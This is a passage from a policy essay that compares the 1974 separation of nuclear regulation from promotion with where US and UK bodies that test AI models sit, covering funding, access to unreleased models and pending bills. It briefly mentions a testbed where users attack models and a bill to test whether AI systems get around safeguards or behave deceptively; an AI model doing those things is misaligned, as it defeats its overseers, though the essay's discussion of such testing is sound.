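Even with DOE's approval, these companies need an NRC license to sell a commercial plant. By late November 2026, the NRC had finished a rule that lets applicants use analyses, test data and other information from DOE and military demonstration programs. Applicants must also identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial plant, including the site and its hazards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

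The Heritage Foundation and two reactor developers, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, supported the rule. According to FedScoop, supporters see traditional licensing as slow and expensive. If a company has already measured how its fuel behaves, requiring it to repeat the experiment for a second agency would cost money and might not make anyone safer.

The opponents included energy agencies from Oregon and New York and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had campaigned on emergency cooling half a century earlier. They argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, especially if some of the data were classified. They also pointed out that DOE and the military may accept different levels of risk and have different requirements for containing radioactive material.

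The NRC replied that the rule did not delegate the agency's decisions to anyone or change its safety standards, and it added a subsection stating this. On November 23 it issued guidance for applicants whose designs DOE or the military had already authorized. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes the guidance as a voluntary roadmap to the NRC's existing requirements.

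On paper, this is far from automatic approval. But the rule covers analyses as well as measurements, and analyses are less safe to reuse. A measured fuel temperature is useful to any reviewer who knows how the company took it. An analysis also contains judgments about which accidents to consider and how much margin is enough, and the company wrote it to satisfy DOE. An experienced NRC reviewer could work through those judgments again, but a deadline, fewer colleagues and DOE's earlier acceptance would make it easier to agree with them.

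### What is law and what is practice

The basic division has not changed in law. The U.S. Code section *Establishment and transfers* still defines the NRC as "an independent regulatory commission" with five members. It also states that a President may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office, though this protects commissioners only as far as the courts enforce it.

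Congress changed the NRC's mission, so only Congress can reverse that change. The new rules on DOE data and contested hearings are also binding, but a later commission could replace them through new rulemaking. The executive orders are easier to undo, since another President could withdraw them. The House has passed a bill that would make the limits on the safeguards committee more permanent by writing them into law, and the bill was pending in the Senate in November 2026.

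The White House has gained influence over the NRC mostly through practice, and the NRC has lost experienced staff in the same way. The effects of the staff losses may last longest, because a new President can revoke an order in a day but cannot quickly replace people who spent decades reviewing reactors.

DOE's approval of private reactors is also mainly a new use of an existing power. The Atomic Energy Act already allowed the department to authorize reactors for research, development and demonstration. DOE began using this power for reactors that companies own and intend to turn into products.

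Section 202 of the 1974 Act requires DOE to get an NRC license for its own demonstration reactors. Yet under the pilot program, Last Energy can test the core of its commercial reactor with only DOE's approval, and the company says the test will help it validate "commercial-ready performance." Section 202 may not apply to a private reactor, but Congress wanted the NRC involved early, and the program delays that involvement until after the first reactor has run.

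## What does the precedent imply for government bodies that test AI systems?

The main American and British bodies that test AI systems belong to departments that also promote AI, much as the AEC's licensing staff belonged to an agency that promoted reactors. The 1974 Act gave the nuclear regulator its own commissioners, along with research money and the right to use the promoter's laboratories. Congress could fairly easily create separate commissioners for AI. Giving them similar access to technical expertise is harder, because companies employ most of the people who understand the newest AI models, and a government reorganization cannot reassign them.

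### Testers inside promotional departments

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. According to NIST, its parent agency within the Commerce Department, which specializes in measurement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it has done most of its work so far under the older name.

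Commerce exists largely to help American business grow. Under Lutnick's 2025 changes, as the nonprofit SSTI summarized them, the center became the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, and was also to help companies develop voluntary standards. The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists a July 2025 order on exporting American AI technology, "from chips to models to standards," and Commerce runs the export program. But Commerce does not build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, so its conflict of interest is milder than the AEC's.

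The center is very small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, that is less than 5 percent of what the NRC's first budget plan set aside for safety research alone, and the $10 million has to cover all the center's expenses, including staff and computing.

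CAISI has no legal power to make companies submit models for testing. It tests them under voluntary agreements, the first of which it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since joined, and that the agreements cover tests both before and after release. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, citing NIST, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies never released.

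On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that kept the arrangement voluntary. It called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics.

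Most of the recent model evaluations that NIST lists among CAISI's publications concern Chinese systems from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Several of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI can test them without permission. It can test unreleased American models only with the developer's consent, and the public has seen much less of what it learned about them.

In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The center had not stopped entirely, since NIST's list includes an entry on a Chinese model released on August 14 and guidance on AI incidents under the center's new name.

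The center has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also its acting director. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the center.

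Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for attracting AI investment and spreading the use of AI. The department also pays for the country's public AI supercomputers, so the institute's budget and some of its computing depend on a body that promotes AI. Like CAISI, the institute relies on companies' consent to test unreleased models.

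AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. The two bodies have tested models together. They have similar legal powers and parent departments, so a difference in independence cannot explain the funding gap. A government can have a well-funded tester inside a department that promotes the industry, at least while ministers support it.

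### What the Energy Department tests and builds

DOE has some of the world's largest supercomputers, and its laboratories already do some AI testing. In April 2026 the department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, introduced a test platform called Mjölnir. Utilities, grid operators and researchers can upload an AI model and attack it to see whether it behaves unsafely or leaks sensitive data. Edwards (2026), in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*, describes the platform as a way to compare models before using them in the power system. That helps a utility choose a product, but it is a much narrower job than finding out whether a new frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

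DOE has a larger role in developing AI than in testing it. In November 2025 Trump ordered it to lead the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. The program connects supercomputers, AI systems, experimental facilities and scientific data. That December, DOE signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In March 2026 it offered research teams $293 million, about 29 times CAISI's annual budget, to apply AI to 26 scientific and technical problems.

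Google and Microsoft are DOE's partners in developing AI, and CAISI tests both companies' models. If DOE took over the testing, it would be judging the products of companies whose help it needs for its own AI program.

In 2024, Congress considered a bill that would have combined the two jobs. According to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, the bill would have spent $2.4 billion a year for five years on a program that both developed AI and evaluated its risks. The US Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, the bill itself, described DOE's 17 national laboratories as employing more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and mentioned the classified computers that DOE uses to maintain nuclear weapons. Congress did not pass the bill.

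NIST announced in August that it had also joined the Genesis Mission (NIST, 2026). It participates through centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, which are outside CAISI. But CAISI's acting director also heads an agency that helps develop AI for the government.

### Proposals to put the testing somewhere else

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Department of Energy (DOE) to test AI systems. Their bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require the secretary of energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. DOE would have 90 days to start the program and would offer standardized and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

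The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in testing and, on request, to supply materials that could include code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. That is far more access than CAISI has now. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the penalty for noncompliance as at least $1 million a day.

However, the bill provides no new funding. DOE would have to find the money in its existing budget, and the tests would compete with the Genesis Mission for computers and specialists. Milton Shaw's division faced a similar choice between light-water safety research and the breeder reactor, and favored the breeder.

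Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that DOE would not regulate AI systems under the bill. It would send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight each year. But the *Review* calls the duty to provide information, backed by fines, a "de facto regulatory scheme" and says it would certainly grow into active regulation. If that is right, DOE would develop, promote and regulate AI, the combination of roles Congress broke up in 1974.

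The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and was still there in June 2026. A year after introducing it, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

A narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would use DOE only for the subject it knows best, nuclear risk. The national laboratories would test whether AI systems could produce sensitive nuclear information, get around safeguards or behave deceptively. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to provide access. The program would last seven years. In support of the bill, Jacobs said that no one wanted "another Three-Mile Island," though the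 laboratories' knowledge of weapons is more relevant to these tests than their knowledge of reactors.

In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would have the National Security Agency (NSA) test AI models. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects government communications. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models before release for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

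Other members of Congress would strengthen CAISI where it is. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient." Roll Call reports that he offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and one to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

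FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan that would authorize the $100 million. A Senate proposal, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have NIST coordinate tests with DOE and the National Science Foundation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* says the tests would use DOE's laboratories. The Senate proposal is the closest of these to the arrangement in section 205, because a tester in one department would use another department's facilities.

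Supporters of a new agency have published fewer details. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from AI's risks. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan that November, has proposed an independent AI safety agency. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists both proposals among the ideas likely to come before the next Congress.

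Any of these bills that Congress does not pass will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but that the form this will take is unclear.

Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because they want to keep their authority over AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader on December 1. The AEC's experience is a reason to be cautious about a joint committee, because the joint committee that oversaw the AEC mostly urged it to build reactors faster.

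### Where the expertise is

The table compares the NRC after the 1974 split with CAISI in 2026 and with a DOE program under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

| | NRC after the split | CAISI in 2026 | DOE under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the test equipment? | ERDA, then DOE, owned the test reactors. Manufacturers owned some smaller rigs. | Companies own the leading models. CAISI can run open-weight models itself. | Companies own the models. DOE owns supercomputers that could run tests. |
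| Who employs the experts? | Mostly the contractors that run the laboratories | Mostly the companies | The companies, and laboratory contractors for weapons knowledge |
| Who pays? | The NRC, from its own research budget | Congress, through Commerce | DOE, with no new money |
| Who can refuse access? | DOE must supply services the NRC needs and pays for, but the two can disagree about priority. | Any company | Covered developers could refuse only by risking large fines. |
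| Is the promoter also a developer? | Yes | No, apart from NIST's part in the Genesis Mission | Yes |

In 1974 Congress could order ERDA to help the NRC because the government owned the laboratories. The leading AI developers are private companies, so the government cannot send their researchers to a government testing body.

Congress is aware of the imbalance. When the House Science Committee considered Obernolte's CAISI bill, he warned that advanced AI research might happen "only behind closed doors" at large companies that could afford the computing. The committee voted 29 to 0 for another of his bills, which would give academic researchers and students access to shared computing and data. The bill could help train more people who understand the technology, but it would not let them examine a company's unreleased model.

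CAISI's dependence on AI companies is therefore more like the AEC licensing staff's dependence on reactor manufacturers than its dependence on Shaw. Like AI companies, General Electric and Westinghouse knew things about their products that regulators did not. But their reactors needed a license, and a reviewer could hold up the application until the data arrived. An AI company can sell a model in the United States without a license, so CAISI has no approval to withhold when it wants more data.

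Nuclear weapons expertise does fit the 1974 pattern. To judge whether a model gives dangerous help with a nuclear weapon, a tester needs people who know how such weapons work. Most of them are in DOE's laboratories, and some of what they know is secret. Gottheimer says private testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A government tester has to borrow expertise from companies to learn how a model behaves and from government laboratories to learn which answers are dangerous.

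AI tests are easier to reproduce than reactor experiments. A tester with a model and enough computing power can run the same questions thousands of times without a facility like the LOFT reactor in Idaho. It can also own the test. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed under a research agreement with CAISI. The questions cover information with both useful and harmful applications.

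Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need tests that models have not seen before, because models learn to do well on widely distributed ones (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). That is a good argument for a government test collection. But Scale sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025. The NRC's conflict-of-interest law would have required Scale to disclose relationships like these before advising the regulator.

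### What a split of CAISI would move

Suppose Congress took CAISI out of the Commerce Department in 2027 and made it an independent commission. None of the proposals above describes such a split in detail, so the judgments below are inferences from the nuclear record.

The new commission would receive CAISI's employees, its $10 million and its test methods. It would also want CAISI's agreements with the companies, but those are voluntary, and a company willing to work with Commerce might be less willing to sign with a commission that had power over it. If Congress wanted the commission to test unreleased models without interruption, it would have to require companies to provide access from the first day.

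NIST would keep its other measurement specialists, including those in its Information Technology Laboratory, which works with CAISI on voluntary standards. It would probably also keep AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported the platform's launch in July 2026. Congress left whole laboratories with ERDA in 1974 because they served many purposes, and the same reasoning would apply to NIST. DOE would keep its supercomputers and weapons specialists, and the companies would keep their models and nearly all the people who built them.

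The commission would also lose the services that Commerce provides, such as payroll, buildings and lawyers. The NRC had this problem in 1975, and Congress authorized $2.2 million partly in response. In today's dollars, that is at least as much as CAISI's entire budget. An agency much smaller than the NRC would need less, but overhead could still use up a large share of its money.

A clause like section 205 could guarantee the commission access to DOE's computers and weapons experts by requiring DOE to do paid work for it, such as running a model or having the experts judge the model's answers. The clause should also set whose work comes first when both agencies want the same people, which Congress did not do in 1974. DOE would have an obvious reason to favor the Genesis Mission.

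The commission would need a separate law to get access to the companies' models, and that law would have to define access carefully. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), told AP that a test which only checks whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. The commission would therefore need records of every step a system took. For some tests, it would also need a version of the system without the safeguards that the company adds for the public.

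Access also has to come quickly. The NRC's usual steps for hiring a laboratory would not fit in the 30 days the June 2026 order allows. The commission would have to sign agreements with laboratories and outside experts in advance and call on them when a model arrived.

A deadline can also defeat a compulsory review. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would let a developer deploy its model if the government did not finish the review in time. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a staff as small as CAISI's might leave many reviews unfinished.

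The NRC began with the AEC's licensing staff and most of its safety research managers. CAISI has no comparable group to transfer, so a new commission would have to recruit, mostly from companies that can pay far more. A cap on technical experts, like the one in Obernolte's bill, would make recruiting harder.

Short-term appointments could help. CAISI already invites guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that Representative Vince Fong has proposed a pilot program to bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into the government's cybersecurity agency. But an appointee who expects to return to an AI developer has a conflict of interest. The AEC took that risk in 1956, when it chose a Monsanto employee, on leave from the company, to run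 its hazard reviews.

The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House is also a transfer of staff, though a very small one. It would take experienced people from an office that has few, and it would bring the testers closer to the people who set the country's AI policy. Congress had the opposite aim in 1974, when it separated the nuclear regulators from the officials who promoted nuclear power.

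A separate research budget was probably the most useful thing the NRC received, and Congress could give CAISI one without moving the center. The $100 million in the Obernolte-Trahan draft would bring CAISI's funding slightly above UK AISI's. But the draft would only authorize the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. Commerce could also influence how the center used the money unless the law reserved it for tests the center chose.

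Lawmakers might prefer to charge AI developers a fee, as they charged utilities for nuclear waste disposal. But relying on a single fee is risky, as the NRC's research center in San Antonio found when payments from the waste fund stopped.

Congress could pay a nonprofit research center to evaluate AI models for the commission and forbid it to work for developers. This would give the commission advisers who are independent of the companies, just as the NRC's center gave the NRC advisers who did not work for DOE. The center could also offer higher salaries than the civil service and build up experience from one model to the next.

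In November 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched a similar testing program at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and access to the state's $500 million computing partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. They are independent and have computing power, but they have no right to see unreleased models, so they are likely to find problems only after the public has started using them.

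The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. CAISI and UK AISI also test models, so the paper goes too far in saying that safety claims about AI now rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. But a testing firm may hesitate to criticize the company that decides whether to hire it again, and the proposal addresses that weakness.

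Of the four, guaranteed access would probably make the most difference to CAISI. The NRC began with licensing power and knowledgeable reviewers but lacked control over experiments. CAISI has neither licensing power nor a large staff, so even a generous budget would not let it examine a model that a company chose to withhold.

### Separation or proximity?

The best argument for separation is that the people who promote a technology can suppress or soften bad news about it. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that decisions about AI safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye" but were not. He thinks the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan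 experts to make policy.

The AEC's handling of the Semiscale results supports Toh's concern. Nobody has shown that Commerce or the White House altered a CAISI finding. But outsiders have little way to check, because CAISI cut back its publications in the same year that it lost two directors and the White House took a larger part in running it.

The White House also promotes AI enthusiastically. Its AI website says of the international race, "We intend to win it." CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump created the force to keep America in the lead. In September he had praised AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" after they signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

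Supporters of keeping testers close to promoters argue that a distant office would be easy to ignore. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce were the reason to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions about AI. Others told AP that the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument is plausible, because a regulator can hold important knowledge that no one acts on, as the NRC did before Three Mile Island. But the NRC's warnings got lost inside an independent agency, so the remedy was better management rather than a closer relationship with the President.

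Senator Maria Cantwell makes a different case for NIST, saying her Future of AI Innovation Act would bring companies and government experts together to write voluntary standards and create new assessment tools. Companies may speak more openly to an agency that cannot punish them, and NIST has long measured things that industry cares about. Senator Mark Warner also wants NIST to lead the testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, although a developer might reasonably prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

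Maloy supports DOE, arguing that the country's laboratories already have the world's leading nuclear security experts. She is right about nuclear questions, and building a second group of experts would be wasteful. But this doesn't mean DOE should run all AI testing. An outside tester could pay the laboratories to answer the nuclear questions and interpret the answers itself, as the NRC already does.

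As long as CAISI only gives advice, a law could fix much of what worries Toh without moving the center. Congress could let CAISI choose its own tests, give its director a fixed term, and require the center to publish its findings, except for dangerous details. These protections would be weaker than a separate commission's, but commissions can also come under political pressure, as when the White House dismissed NRC Commissioner Christopher Hanson in 2025.

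The case for separation becomes much stronger if the tester's department gains power over companies. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which had 11 cosponsors from both parties by November 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk." The secretary, who is also in charge of promoting American AI exports, would then decide whether to stop one of the country's leading AI products, probably on CAISI's advice. The AEC's commissioners were likewise responsible for both promoting and regulating reactors.
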